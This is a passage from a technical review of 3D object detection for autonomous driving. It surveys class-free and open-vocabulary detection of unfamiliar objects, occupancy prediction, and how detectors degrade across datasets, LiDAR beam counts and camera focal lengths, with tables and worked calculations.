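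The detector may miss most unfamiliar objects. It missed most of the rescaled training examples that Kösel and colleagues prepared, so they had to take the features from the labelled positions instead. The metrics also ignore boxes on unlabelled objects. In one scene, the detector reported a signboard as a pedestrian and the 2024 method correctly marked it as unknown, but the metrics did not count this because nuScenes has no class for signboards.

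Point-level methods such as NDP score every point in the sweep, so they can flag an object that has no bounding box. An object goes unscored only if no beam hits it, which can happen when a half-metre-high object is 50 m from a 32-beam scanner.

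## Finding objects without a fixed list of classes

To stop for a sofa in the lane, a vehicle must detect where the sofa is and how much space it takes up, but it doesn't have to recognize it as a sofa. *Identifying Unknown Instances for Autonomous Driving* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes a driver who sees a small black creature far ahead, changes lanes, and only later learns that it was a raccoon. *Lidar Panoptic Segmentation in an Open World* (Chakravarthy, Ganesina and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an unattended stroller rolling along the road. Few class lists would include it, but the vehicle must still stop, yield or change lanes.

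The argument is strongest when the object is stationary and the car has room to drive around it, and weaker when avoiding the object is itself risky. For example, a plastic bag and a rock of the same size can produce similar LiDAR points, but braking hard for the bag could cause a rear-end collision, while driving over the rock could wreck the car. Later sweeps may help tell them apart, but only if the bag drifts or changes shape.

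Knowing what an object is also helps to predict its movement. Suppose a deer stands 2 m from the lane as a car approaches at 50 km/h. The car needs about 14 m to stop at a deceleration of 7 m/s², and a deer running at 5 m/s reaches the lane in 0.4 seconds. A tracker can measure the deer's speed only once it starts running, which is too late if the car is 10 m away by then. Slowing down earlier makes sense for a deer but not for a litter bin of the same size.

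Finer distinctions can matter too. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (Deniz and Koçyiğit, 2026) notes that ambulances behave unlike ordinary trucks and that a child is not an average pedestrian. *OV-SCAN* (Chow et al., 2025) makes the same point about fire trucks and school buses. Class-free detection can therefore support emergency braking, but a planner that must predict movement or weigh how harmful a collision would be also needs some information about what the object is.

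### Removing the ground and clustering the rest

The simplest class-free method uses only geometry and needs no training:

1. Find the ground. RANSAC, an algorithm that tolerates outliers, fits a plane through a few random points and counts how many other points lie close to it. It repeats this many times and keeps the best plane.
2. Remove the points near that plane.
3. Cluster the remaining points. DBSCAN, a standard clustering algorithm, links points that lie within a set distance of each other and discards isolated points as noise.
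4. Draw a box around each cluster.

*Multimodal Detection of Unknown Objects on Roads for Autonomous Driving* (Bogdoll, Eisen et al., 2022) describes a pipeline for finding unknown objects in Waymo recordings. A neural network marks the road in camera images, and RANSAC refines the result with a tolerance of 0.5 m. DBSCAN links LiDAR points on the road that are up to 1 m apart and keeps clusters of at least 30 points. CenterPoint removes the clusters it recognises, and CLIP compares the rest with 16 familiar names, such as "car" and "fire hydrant". If no name reaches a probability of 0.25, the object counts as an anomaly. The pipeline correctly flagged a dumpster on the road, but Bogdoll and colleagues could not measure how often it fails because they had no labels for unusual objects.

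Methods that fit a plane to the road and cluster the points above it will miss a plank 5 cm thick if their height tolerance is loose enough for an ordinary road surface. Tightening the tolerance creates false obstacles, because a road that steepens by 2% rises half a metre above the fitted plane within 25 m. The minimum cluster size also limits the range. With KITTI's 64-beam scanner, a 30-point minimum excludes half-metre objects beyond about 18 m. Waymo's denser LiDAR would reach farther.

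An open manhole has nothing above the ground to cluster. If the scanner is 1.7 m above the road, a beam that lands 20 m ahead descends only 8.5 cm per metre, so it drops about 5 cm while crossing a 0.6 m opening and hits the far wall just below the road surface. The scan lines are nearly 2 m apart on the road at that distance, so most sweeps would miss the hole.

Cables are hard to detect because they are thin. At 20 m, the same scanner's lines are 15 cm apart on an upright surface, so a horizontal cable 2 cm thick has about a 13% chance of lying on one, ignoring beam width. A sagging cable crosses the lines at only a few points, which DBSCAN may discard as noise. A classifier that runs after clustering cannot recover any of these objects.

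The boxes also score poorly on the usual metrics. *3D Open-Vocabulary Detection via Visual Alignment and Generative Captions* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that raw DBSCAN boxes on Waymo had an AP of 4.8 for vehicles and zero for pedestrians and cyclists, even with the true class names supplied and a lenient IoU threshold of 0.4. One reason is that a cluster covers only the visible surface of an object. If the laser reaches only the last 0.3 m of a 4.2 m hatchback, the IoU is at most 0.07. The near edge of the box is still in the right place, so a vehicle could brake for the hatchback.

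### Learning which points belong together

Wong and colleagues' open-set instance segmentation network (OSIS) keeps the clustering step but adds a learned measure of similarity. It assigns each LiDAR point a feature vector φ. Training moves the vectors of points on the same object closer together and those of points on different objects farther apart.

The network first deals with familiar objects. It predicts a prototype for each detected vehicle, pedestrian or motorbike and for the road, consisting of an average vector μ and a variance σ². The score for assigning a point to a prototype is

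s = −‖φ − μ‖² / (2σ²) − (F/2) log σ²

where *F* is the number of features. A learned constant *U* is the score for belonging to none of them. With σ² = 1, a point at a squared distance of 0.5 from a car's prototype scores −0.25, and a point at a squared distance of 8 scores −4. If *U* is −2, the first point joins the car and the second becomes unknown, unless another prototype fits it better.

DBSCAN then groups the unknown points using both their positions **x** and their feature vectors:

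d² = β‖**x**_i − **x**_j‖² + (1 − β)‖φ_i − φ_j‖²

The weight β determines how much physical distance counts. To test the grouping alone, Wong and colleagues used the true labels to remove all familiar points. Grouping by position only gave an unknown quality (UQ) of 58.1, and using both position and features gave 74.3.

In the full test on TOR4D, a dataset from North American cities, OSIS found 71.3% of 10,127 labelled unknown objects and had a UQ of 66.0. On Rare4D, a collection of 289 rare objects such as forklifts, tractors and horses, it found 66.5% and had a UQ of 62.5. In one failure, OSIS marked a construction vehicle as unknown but outlined it correctly, so a self-driving car could still have avoided it.

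Wong and colleagues chose UQ, which ignores false alarms, because annotators had labelled only removable objects. Otherwise, a correct outline around a flag fixed to a building would count as an error. TOR4D treats everything except vehicles, pedestrians, motorbikes and road as unknown, and OSIS trained on such points as examples of "unknown", so it could learn what many of these things look like without class names.

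### Separating objects at several scales

A single clustering distance rarely suits every object. DBSCAN may merge a pedestrian with a parked car at 1.2 m and split a truck into pieces at 0.3 m. OWL, the method by Chakravarthy and colleagues, therefore clusters the points at six distances from 1.25 m down to 0.32 m, producing a tree in which large clusters divide into smaller ones. A small network scores how much each cluster looks like one complete object, and an algorithm picks non-overlapping clusters so that the lowest score among them is as high as possible.

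Before clustering, a segmentation network assigns every point to a known class or to "other", which OWL learns from rare labelled categories. Together these steps perform panoptic segmentation, which gives each point a class and separates countable objects. When Chakravarthy and colleagues replaced the predicted classes with the true ones, the method recovered 97.2% of the labelled objects in SemanticKITTI's validation set. Grouping points into familiar objects is thus fairly easy once the points have the right class.

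Unfamiliar objects are harder to find. Chakravarthy and colleagues trained on SemanticKITTI and tested on KITTI-360, which covers other districts of Karlsruhe with the same type of scanner but labels more classes, including trailers, vending machines and bins. OWL found 45.1% of the unknown objects, while 4D-PLS, which uses the same point classifier but a learned grouping step, found 2.0%. Both had an IoU of 11.4% for unknown points, so OWL's advantage comes from better clustering. The main weakness is point classification, which often mistook trailers for cars, for example.

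The choice of training classes also affected how many unknown objects OWL found. It found 45.1% of them when "other" included bicycles, motorcycles, poles and traffic signs, but 26.8% when Chakravarthy and colleagues made these known classes and left only the rarest categories in "other". This also changed which test objects counted as unknown, so the variety of training examples may explain only part of the drop.

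### Unknown objects in the training data

Several of the "unknown" classes in the KITTI-360 test had served as "other" during training. Mohan, Hindel and colleagues (2025) object to this kind of leakage in *Open-Set LiDAR Panoptic Segmentation Guided by Uncertainty-Aware Learning*, and Nekrasov and colleagues also criticised it in CODA. Mohan and colleagues removed the shared classes, including bicycles, poles and traffic signs, from the test and compared OWL with their own method, ULOPS. Each cell shows the share of unknown objects found, then UQ, both in percent.

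| Method | Original test | Shared classes removed |
|---|---|---|
| 4D-PLS | 2.0 / 1.3 | 2.2 / 1.1 |
| OWL | 45.1 / 36.3 | 28.6 / 23.1 |
| ULOPS | 47.3 / 38.6 | 45.3 / 35.3 |

OWL's recall fell by more than a third, while ULOPS's fell by two points on the same objects. The small drop for ULOPS shows that the remaining objects are not much harder for every method, so OWL seems to have relied on familiarity with the shared classes.

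ULOPS measures how much evidence the network has for each known class. For every voxel, it outputs a number α_k for each of *K* classes, with α_k − 1 as the evidence. The uncertainty is

u = K / Σ_k α_k

Mohan and colleagues print the fraction upside down, but they describe uncertainty as rising when evidence is lacking. With nine known classes and no evidence for any of them, every α is 1 and *u* is 1. If the evidence is 91 for "car" and zero for the other classes, the α values add up to 100 and *u* falls to 0.09. ULOPS marks a voxel as unknown if its uncertainty is at least three standard deviations above the average, then clusters the unknown voxels with DBSCAN.

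ULOPS also learns from labelled examples of unknown objects, which raise its uncertainty for such objects. Without these examples, UQ on the stricter test fell from 35.3 to 27.9. Softmax probabilities in the same network achieved only 0.5, so the evidence measure works to some extent without the examples.

On nuScenes, Mohan and colleagues used barriers, traffic cones and trailers as unknown examples in training, then tested on other classes, including buses, construction vehicles, bicycles and motorcycles. ULOPS found 30.6% of the unknown objects and OWL found 20.7%. The reported UQ for ULOPS is 27.3, but UQ should be the product of recall and outline quality, which is about 22 here, so the recall is safer to rely on.

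The same objection applies to DOSS, which Deng, Chen and colleagues (2025) present in *A Novel Decomposed Feature-Oriented Framework for Open-Set Semantic Segmentation on LiDAR Data*. DOSS marks unknown points but does not separate them into objects. One part of the network assigns known classes, and another, as in LIDO, learns long feature vectors for known classes and short ones for anything else. For a voxel with feature vector **f**, the main loss is

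- max(η − ‖**f**‖², 0) if the voxel belongs to a known class
- ‖**f**‖² otherwise

With η = 1, the loss is zero for a known voxel once the squared length of its vector reaches 1, and for any other voxel only when that length is zero. Deng and colleagues held out barriers, construction vehicles, traffic cones and trailers in nuScenes, and the class "other vehicle" in SemanticKITTI. Their method's area under the precision-recall curve, which is close to AP, was 51.8 on nuScenes and 50.6 on SemanticKITTI, compared with 7.9 and 5.0 for maximum logit.

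Deng and colleagues say they did not train on data from the held-out classes. However, the second line of the loss requires voxels outside the known classes, so the network learns from some kind of unlabelled data. Adding this loss raised the nuScenes score from 17.0 to 49.7, by far the largest gain of any component. DOSS is slow, processing 2.58 sweeps per second on a laptop graphics card.

Chakravarthy and colleagues argue that using outlier examples is realistic, and a company's recordings will contain many unlabelled objects. This justifies training on such objects, but not testing on the same kinds of object.

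### Searching for objects by name

The class-free methods do not name unfamiliar objects. Open-vocabulary detectors can name them without labelled 3D boxes for their classes, because they use networks trained to connect images with text.

CLIP has one network that turns an image into a vector and another that does the same for text. As Bogdoll and colleagues explain, its training used 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. Training raises the cosine similarity between each image and its own text and lowers it for mismatched pairs. To classify an object, CLIP compares the image vector **v** with a text vector **t** for every candidate name:

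cos(**v**, **t**) = **v** · **t** / (‖**v**‖ ‖**t**‖)

An image of a sofa might have a similarity of 0.29 with "sofa", 0.21 with "car" and 0.18 with "pedestrian". CLIP would label it "sofa", or "car" if "sofa" were not on the list. ALOOD instead rejects objects that match no known name well.

The method must then locate the named object in 3D. An image detector draws a 2D box around each object that matches a requested name. This box corresponds to a frustum, a pyramid-shaped volume with its tip cut off, which widens with distance from the camera. The frustum contains the object, but also the road in front of it and perhaps a wall behind it. LiDAR points in the frustum show the possible distances, and the method must decide which points belong to the object.

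*Find n' Propagate* (Etchegaray, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses such frustums to propose 3D boxes for new classes. It compares several camera views and filters the proposals by point density to improve detection of distant objects, according to *OpenBox* (2025), a paper on automatic 3D labelling. The accepted boxes become training labels for a 3D detector. These labels are biased towards objects near the camera, so a "remote simulator" randomly varies them during training. Etchegaray and colleagues report a 53% improvement in recall for new classes and up to 3.97 times the average precision (AP). Both figures are relative, so they do not show how many objects the detector still misses.

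### The strongest methods of 2026

Deniz and Koçyiğit combine SAM3 with simple geometric rules. Their method needs no training on driving data:

1. SAM3 searches six camera images for 13 prompts, such as "car", "traffic cone" and "excavator", and outlines every match.
2. The method projects the LiDAR points into the images and collects those inside each outline.
3. It discards points too far from the median distance. The tolerance is 2.5 m for cars and 1.5 m for pedestrians.
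4. If at least three points remain, it places a box using the typical size of the class. For vehicles with eight or more points, it also fits a rectangle to the visible sides.
5. It merges nearby boxes of the same class and tracks objects over time to estimate speed and heading.

The method reached a mean AP of 29.8 on nuScenes, half the 59.6 reached by a CenterPoint detector trained on human labels. SAM3 found and correctly named 84% of the objects in the images, so most of the loss occurs in later steps. When Deniz and Koçyiğit replaced the positions and sizes of matched boxes with CenterPoint's, mean AP rose to 41.3. The method's mean AP fell to 18.3 when it estimated distances from camera images instead of LiDAR.

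The detector by Huang and colleagues at Waymo needs only LiDAR while driving. During training, RANSAC and DBSCAN find clusters of LiDAR points without class names. An image network extracts features from the matching part of the camera image, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model that accepts images, describes each object's type, appearance, surroundings and actions. The detector learns to produce vectors close to both the image features and the descriptions. At test time, it compares its vectors with any text the user supplies.

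The detector reached a mean AP of 44.7 on Waymo without human labels, compared with 35.3 for the best earlier method in the same test. The IoU threshold was only 0.4, so the result is not comparable with standard Waymo scores. On nuScenes, the detector reached 36.9 after training on human-drawn boxes without class names. Those boxes covered the same kinds of object as the test, so the nuScenes result measures how well the detector names objects more than how well it finds them.

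Learning from clusters across the whole scene improved detection. When Huang and colleagues used image features only from the regions of labelled objects, mean AP in the overhead view fell from 44.8 to 32.3. The clusters can include walls and bushes, but the benefit of their variety apparently outweighs the harm from this noise.

### Surplus boxes and missing names

Open-vocabulary detectors can find most objects and still have low precision. At the lowest confidence threshold, the method by Deniz and Koçyiğit produces roughly a million boxes for about 122,000 labelled objects. Even if it found every object, about seven in eight boxes would be wrong or redundant. Raising the threshold to 0.5 leaves 143,012 boxes and lowers mean AP from 29.8 to 25.4. The extra boxes barely lower AP because most of them rank last, but they could make a vehicle brake unnecessarily.

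Some boxes are duplicates, because two cameras may see the same object or two prompts may match it. Merging boxes within a class does not remove these duplicates if one outline is labelled "truck" and another "trailer". SAM3 found 79.5% of trailers under the right name, yet their AP was 0.9 out of 100, partly because "truck" outlines often had higher confidence. Size also contributed, since a box centred on the visible end of a 12 m trailer can miss the true centre by several metres. The Waymo detector's AP for trailers on nuScenes was similarly low, at 0.4.

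Other boxes are irrelevant to driving. For example, the prompt "person" also matched people on billboards, so Deniz and Koçyiğit changed it to "pedestrian". Labels can also make precision look worse than it is, because nuScenes counts a correct box around a police car as a false alarm. To show the effect of wrong names, Huang and colleagues gave every box all three Waymo classes, and mean AP fell from 44.7 to 5.0.

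Someone must also supply the class names. Many detectors need them before training, which Huang and colleagues criticise because each new class then requires new training data and retraining. Their own detector accepts new names after training, but a person still has to think of them. *Auto-Vocabulary 3D Object Detection* (2025) raises the related objection that standard tests measure how well a model matches the user's list, not whether it discovers anything outside it.

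A longer list of prompts takes more time to process, because SAM3 runs a separate query for each one. With 13 prompts, the nuScenes validation set took about an hour on a data-centre graphics card, or 0.6 seconds for each set of six images. The method also needs a typical size and a distance tolerance for each new class before it can draw a box. Deniz and Koçyiğit suggest prompts such as "stroller" and "road debris", but they measured accuracy only on the ten nuScenes classes. The OpenAD benchmark tests a wider range of classes.

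### Predicting which space is occupied

Occupancy prediction replaces bounding boxes with a 3D grid. For each cell, or voxel, a network predicts whether it is free or occupied and, in semantic versions, its class. This suits objects that fit badly into a box, such as a crane arm or a pole sticking out of a truck. The planner could avoid every occupied voxel in its path, so the network would not need to classify an unfamiliar object such as a sofa. In principle, LiDAR measurements can provide the occupancy targets for training without a class list, so training need not treat an unlabelled object as empty space.

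A network may still fail to recognise unfamiliar shapes as occupied. Camera-based versions must infer depth from learned cues, and semantic versions still choose from a fixed list of classes. *Out-of-Distribution Semantic Occupancy Prediction* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) shows that common methods assign unfamiliar objects to known classes. The paper's alternative, OccOoD, combines features from the voxel grid and an overhead view, then uses entropy and cosine similarity to calculate an out-of-distribution score for each voxel.

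To test OccOoD, Zhang and colleagues used an image generator to add 26 kinds of unusual object to KITTI and KITTI-360 scenes. They estimated the objects' distances and placed them in the voxel grid, accounting for what would block the camera's view. They also converted two real sequences from the STU dataset. OccOoD detected unusual objects poorly in the altered KITTI scenes (AUROC 65.5%) and the real sequences (65.4%), and no better than chance in the altered KITTI-360 scenes (47.9%). Its mean IoU for familiar classes was also only 16.8% on SemanticKITTI, so the underlying grid was often wrong.

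AUROC does not measure whether the network marked the unusual voxels as occupied, which matters more for avoiding a collision. A planner could still avoid a sofa if the model labeled all its voxels "car", but might hit it if the model left the sofa out of the reconstructed scene.

*OccAny* (2026) describes a model trained on five urban datasets and tested on two others, SemanticKITTI and nuScenes. This shows whether occupancy prediction can cope with new places and cameras, but it is a limited test of unfamiliar objects because most objects in those datasets are ordinary cars, people and buildings. Adding language does not ensure that a model can handle unfamiliar objects either. *LOC* (2025), which describes a method for predicting occupancy with classes named in text, attributes some inaccurate predictions to errors and limited generalisation in the underlying image-text network.

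## New regions and new sensors

A detector that works well in the city where its training data was collected can lose most of its accuracy in another country, even in good weather. The cars there may be larger or smaller, the laser scanner may have fewer beams, and the camera may magnify more. Annotators on different projects also draw boxes by different rules. These are all forms of covariate shift, because the objects still belong to known classes.

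### Five datasets and one class

In *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained LiDAR detectors on five datasets and tested each detector on all five. The datasets were KITTI, nuScenes, Waymo Open, Argoverse (recorded in Miami and Pittsburgh with two stacked 32-beam scanners) and Lyft Level 5 (recorded in Palo Alto). They converted all the data to KITTI's format and kept only cars within 70 m that appear in the front camera's view. The table gives the AP of PointRCNN, which works on the raw points, for cars of moderate difficulty at a 3D IoU threshold of 0.7.

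| Trained on | KITTI | Argoverse | nuScenes | Lyft | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 68.9 | 22.3 | 8.3 | 33.7 | 12.3 |
| Argoverse | 31.4 | 44.2 | 11.8 | 42.1 | 35.1 |
| nuScenes | 10.7 | 17.1 | 21.2 | 25.0 | 30.8 |
| Lyft | 34.3 | 35.3 | 12.3 | 65.5 | 53.2 |
| Waymo | 13.2 | 29.8 | 13.7 | 53.8 | 67.9 |

The KITTI and Waymo detectors each scored almost 70 on their own data and about 13 on each other's. The nuScenes detector did better on Waymo than on nuScenes, probably because Waymo's scanners record about ten times as many points per car. Wang and colleagues conclude that sensor quality matters more in testing than in training. They also found KITTI the worst dataset to train on for use on other datasets, although the KITTI detector had only about a third as many training scenes as the others.

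The loss in accuracy grows with distance. On KITTI cars within 30 m, the detector trained on Waymo kept 64% of the bird's-eye-view average precision (AP) of the detector trained on KITTI, but it kept only 19% at 50 to 70 m.

### A well-placed box of the wrong size

The average labelled car is 3.89 m long, 1.62 m wide and 1.53 m high in KITTI, and 4.80 m long, 2.11 m wide and 1.79 m high in Waymo. Suppose a Waymo-trained detector finds an average KITTI car and gets its centre and heading exactly right, but draws a box of average Waymo size. The car's true box lies entirely inside the predicted one, so the IoU is the ratio of their volumes:

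IoU = (3.89 × 1.62 × 1.53) / (4.80 × 2.11 × 1.79) = 9.6 / 18.1 = 0.53

In the bird's-eye view, the IoU is 6.3/10.1, or 0.62. Both values are below the required 0.7, so the benchmark counts a false alarm and a missed car. A KITTI-trained detector makes the opposite error on Waymo, predicting boxes that are too small, and the IoU is the same. Cars in the other American datasets are smaller than Waymo's, but their average boxes still have a 3D IoU of only 0.61 to 0.65 with KITTI's.

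The laser reaches only the near sides of a car, so a detector has to estimate the car's size partly from its training data. When Wang and colleagues ran the Waymo-trained detector on KITTI, it predicted sizes close to those of Waymo cars, although the KITTI cars were smaller.

They then checked how much of the lost AP came from such boxes and how much from missed cars. Lowering the IoU threshold on KITTI quickly raised the foreign detectors' scores. Below a threshold of 0.4, they performed about as well as the detector trained on KITTI, so they were finding roughly the same cars.

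In another test, Wang and colleagues corrected the size of every detected car's box but left its position and heading unchanged. AP rose from 13.2 to 60.6 for the Waymo-trained detector on KITTI and from 12.3 to 63.0 for the KITTI-trained detector on Waymo. Correct sizes closed 85% and 91%, respectively, of the gap to a detector trained on the target data. The remaining 9% to 15% includes errors in position and heading as well as missed cars.

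These shares are somewhat too high, because the target-trained detector also misjudges sizes but received no correction. When given true sizes, the KITTI detector beat the Argoverse detector on Argoverse, by 50.9 to 44.2. Size explains less of the gap for other pairs, at 44% from Lyft to KITTI and 52% from Argoverse to KITTI.

A vehicle can still brake for an object whose predicted bounding box is the wrong size if the box's near face is in the right place, but a size error is riskier when passing a parked car. If a KITTI-trained detector predicts a box 0.49 m too narrow for an average Waymo vehicle, the free space on each side appears about 0.25 m wider than it is.

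### Correcting the average size

Average car sizes are easy to obtain, so Wang and colleagues used them to adapt the detectors. Their method, statistical normalisation, calculates the difference between the two averages:

Δ = (mean height, width and length in the target) − (the same means in the source)

It adds Δ to the box dimensions of every labelled car in the source data and stretches or shrinks the LiDAR points inside the box to match. The detector then trains a little longer on these altered scenes. The table compares this method with simpler corrections and more demanding ones, using the same AP metric as before.

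| Correction | KITTI to Waymo | Waymo to KITTI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.3 | 13.2 |
| Add Δ to the predicted boxes | 13.1 | 3.7 |
| Retrain on resized source cars | 49.4 | 47.1 |
| Retrain on 10 labelled target scenes | 55.3 | 51.8 |
| Train fully on target data | 67.9 | 68.9 |

Adding Δ, the full difference in average car size, directly to the output can make the results worse. The detector already adjusts its boxes slightly to the cars it measures, so this overcorrects. Using ten labelled local scenes helped more than using the average size, which suggests that labelling a few scenes in a new region is worth the effort.

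Wang and colleagues also tried using average car sizes from sales data instead of the datasets' own averages. Cars sold in the United States were on average 0.75 m longer, 0.14 m wider and 0.26 m taller than those sold in Germany. Corrections based on these figures worked slightly less well but still clearly improved AP.

Geography seems to explain only part of the difference. Cars in the four other datasets are on average 0.37 m wider than KITTI's, more than twice the difference in the sales data. Labelling rules probably contribute too. Waymo puts trucks and other vehicles in the same class as cars, which raises its average, and nuScenes labels some large pickups as trucks, while Argoverse labels them as cars.

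### Changing the anchor at test time

Eskandar and colleagues tested nine LiDAR detectors on six transfers. Three went from Waymo, one each to KITTI, nuScenes and rainy recordings from Kirkland, near Seattle. A fourth went from nuScenes to KITTI, and the other two used KITTI recordings from which the researchers had removed beams.

None of the nine detectors avoided the size problem. When trained on Waymo and tested on KITTI, they had car APs between 5.0 and 21.3. In a separate test with cars only, the anchor-free CenterPoint reached 13.9, compared with 16.4 for SECOND, a voxel detector with anchors. The size bias is therefore in the network's weights as well as the anchors.

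Changing the anchors can correct box sizes without retraining, because an anchor-based head predicts each dimension as a ratio to the anchor. If SECOND learned on Waymo to widen a 1.6 m anchor to 2.11 m, it multiplies the anchor's width by 1.32. With a 1.3 m anchor, the same ratio produces a box 1.71 m wide, close to KITTI's average of 1.62 m.

Eskandar and colleagues searched for the best anchor one dimension at a time. In one run, SECOND started with an AP of 11.1 on KITTI. Shortening the anchor from 3.9 to 3.6 m raised AP to 24.6, then narrowing it from 1.6 to 1.3 m raised AP to 65.0, and reducing its height from 1.56 to 1.5 m raised AP to 68.2. In their main comparison, the search raised SECOND's AP from 16.4 to 66.8.

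At each step, Eskandar and colleagues chose the anchor with the highest AP on labelled KITTI validation data, and they computed the final score on the same data. The result therefore does not apply to a new country without labels, and they state that they do not propose the search as a method for unseen places. They recommend tuning on a small labelled set, which should recover some of the gain. The experiment also confirms, independently of Wang and colleagues, that a Waymo-trained network locates most KITTI cars and mainly gets their dimensions wrong.

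Anchors matter less when object sizes differ less between datasets. For SECOND trained on Waymo and tested on nuScenes, the anchor search raised the score only from 18.7 to 21.3. PointPillars trained on nuScenes scored practically zero on KITTI both before and after tuning, so a wrong anchor did not cause the failure.

Training on cars of many sizes requires no target labels, but it can lower accuracy on some datasets. When Eskandar and colleagues randomly rescaled the cars in the Waymo training scenes, SECOND's AP rose from 16.4 to 41.9 on KITTI but fell from 57.4 to 49.0 on Waymo itself and from 18.7 to 14.1 on nuScenes.

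### Fewer beams and a different field of view

When two real scanners are compared, differences between the places they recorded can affect the results. To isolate the effect of beam count, Eskandar and colleagues reduced KITTI's 64 scan lines to 32 or 16, keeping the streets, cars and labels the same.

Going from dense to sparse LiDAR data was much harder than the reverse. PV-RCNN, a detector that combines voxels with raw points, had a car average precision (AP) of 77.6 on 32 beams but 54.1 on 16, and its pedestrian AP fell from 54.0 to 27.1. By contrast, all the detectors trained on 16 beams scored higher on 64 beams than on 16. Sparse data mainly caused detectors to miss objects, whereas a change of region caused many false alarms, most of which disappeared after anchor tuning.

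Voxel height explains part of the loss. Suppose a car is 1.5 m high, scan lines hit it every 15 cm, and the detector uses voxels 10 cm high. About 10 of the 15 voxels in a column contain points. With half the beams, only about five do, so the network receives a pattern of gaps that was absent from its training data. Voxels 30 cm high would contain points in both cases, though they would blur the car's shape.

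Eskandar and colleagues tested a smaller change, with voxels between 6.25 and 12.5 cm high. The tallest voxels raised mean AP by 3 to 7 points on 16-beam LiDAR and changed it by only 2 or 3 points on 64-beam LiDAR.

Line downsampling, which removes scan lines during training, helped more. It keeps every second line in 30% of the training sweeps and every fourth line in 20%. The table shows AP for PV-RCNN. The oracle is a detector trained on the target data.

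| Training | Cars, 32 beams | Cars, 16 beams | Pedestrians, 16 beams | Cars, Waymo to nuScenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full source data | 77.6 | 54.1 | 27.1 | 20.4 |
| With line downsampling | 82.7 | 71.6 | 51.6 | 24.0 |
| Oracle | 81.5 | 72.7 | 53.1 | 37.9 |

Line downsampling almost matches the oracle on thinned KITTI data and sometimes beats it, but Eskandar and colleagues point out that this method imitates exactly how they made the test data. Between two real scanners, it closed only about a fifth of the gap.

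Pasting extra labelled objects into the training scenes, a common technique meant to improve detection, lowered pedestrian AP on 16-beam LiDAR from 27.1 to 14.5. Eskandar and colleagues suspect that the network overfits to the dense shapes of the pasted people.

Waymo and nuScenes also differ in their vertical field of view. Waymo's 64 lines cover angles from 17.6° below the horizon to 2.4° above it, while the 32 lines in nuScenes cover 30° below to 10° above, so the average angle between lines is about four times as large in nuScenes. From a roof 1.8 m above the road, the highest Waymo beam reaches a height of 2.2 m at a distance of 10 m, and the highest nuScenes beam reaches 3.6 m. A truck 3.5 m high at that distance therefore appears cut off in Waymo and nearly complete in nuScenes. Removing lines cannot reproduce this difference, and Eskandar and colleagues consider field of view the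 hardest sensor difference to overcome.

*Robust LIDAR Sensor-to-Sensor Domain Generalization via Accumulated-Point Scene Completion* (2026) describes a LiDAR segmentation network that takes a single sweep as input but also learns to complete the scene using points collected over several sweeps. Transfers between Waymo and nuScenes worked much better than those involving KITTI. The completion task helped in some cases, but the method did not beat the newest alternatives.

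### How focal length changes distance

A camera's focal length, measured in pixels, determines how large an object appears. By similar triangles, an object of height *H* at distance *Z* covers an image height of

h = f × H / Z

where *f* is the focal length. Solving for distance gives

Z = f × H / h

A network that takes only pixels as input is not given the focal length *f*, so it implicitly learns the value for its training camera. For example, a network might be trained with a focal length of 1,000 pixels and deployed with one of 1,500. A car 1.5 m high at 30 m is then 1,500 × 1.5 / 30 = 75 pixels tall in the new image. With the old focal length, 75 pixels correspond to a distance of 1,000 × 1.5 / 75 = 20 m, so the network places the car 10 m too close.

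In general, the predicted distance is the true distance multiplied by the training focal length and divided by the new one. Switching to a shorter focal length is more dangerous than switching to a longer one because the network overestimates distance. A network trained at a focal length of 1,500 pixels and used at 1,000 would place a car 30 m away at 45 m, and the vehicle might brake too late.

Resizing an image changes its focal length in pixels, so cameras are easier to compare by the ratio of focal length to image height. *Generalizing Monocular 3D Object Detection* (2025) gives twice this ratio as 3.82 for KITTI and 2.82 for nuScenes. With images scaled to the same height, a KITTI-trained network that estimated distance only from apparent size would place a nuScenes car about 41 m away when it was actually 30 m away.

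The usual remedy is to train the network to predict a virtual depth, Z/f, which the software multiplies by the focal length of the camera in use. In the first example, the network was trained to predict 20/1,000 = 0.020 for 75 pixels, and multiplying this by the new camera's focal length of 1,500 gives the correct 30 m. *MonoSOWA* (2025), a method for labelling objects automatically, does the equivalent by rescaling all object positions to one reference focal length.

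This works only if the stated focal length is accurate. *Towards Intrinsic-Aware Monocular 3D Object Detection* (Zhang, Kumar and Liu, 2026) tested detectors on KITTI images rescaled to imitate different lenses. At a focal length of 750 pixels, an error of 15 pixels lowered the AP of an existing detector, MonoCoP, from 22.5 to 15.4, and that of the paper's own detector, MonoIA, from 24.1 to 19.0. This 2% error shifts the estimated position of a car at 30 m by only 0.6 m, but for a car 3.9 m long that alone reduces the IoU to 0.73, just above the threshold.

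### Camera detectors on other datasets

*MAGneT-3D* (Kotb, Meier and colleagues, 2026) tests how well camera detectors work in new places and with different cameras. Its benchmark uses front-camera video from four datasets, with focal lengths from 844 pixels in Lyft to 2,059 in Waymo and horizontal fields of view from 50° in Waymo to 90° in ONCE. The labels are merged into vehicles, pedestrians and bicycles, so the classes stay the same across datasets. OpenAD, by contrast, measures recall on new datasets that also contain new classes.

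The table shows mean AP for detectors trained on nuScenes. The nuScenes scoring allows centre errors of up to 4 m, so a slightly wrong car size has little effect on the score, but a box with a 10 m distance error does not count as a correct detection.

| Detector | nuScenes | Waymo | Lyft | ONCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StreamPETR | 26.5 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 8.2 |
| Sparse4D v3 | 24.8 | 4.4 | 8.6 | 11.1 |
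| Far3D | 28.3 | 2.3 | 5.6 | 9.3 |
| BEVFormer v2 | 21.8 | 6.2 | 2.5 | 10.6 |
| MAGneT-3D | 28.5 | 10.1 | 14.3 | 12.4 |

The four existing detectors lost between half and nine tenths of their accuracy. Some results were even lower with other training data. When trained on Waymo, StreamPETR scored 34.5 on Waymo but 0.8 on Lyft. These detectors normally combine several cameras, but Kotb and colleagues retrained them to use only one, so the scores may understate what a full camera system can do.

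Focal length was only part of the problem. Detectors such as StreamPETR start from a fixed set of learned positions in 3D space, called queries, and adjust them to fit the objects in the image. During training, the queries gather where objects appear in the data. On ONCE, labelled objects span 92° of the view, but StreamPETR's boxes covered only 73°, about the same as on nuScenes. The detector therefore missed almost all objects near the edges of the wider image.

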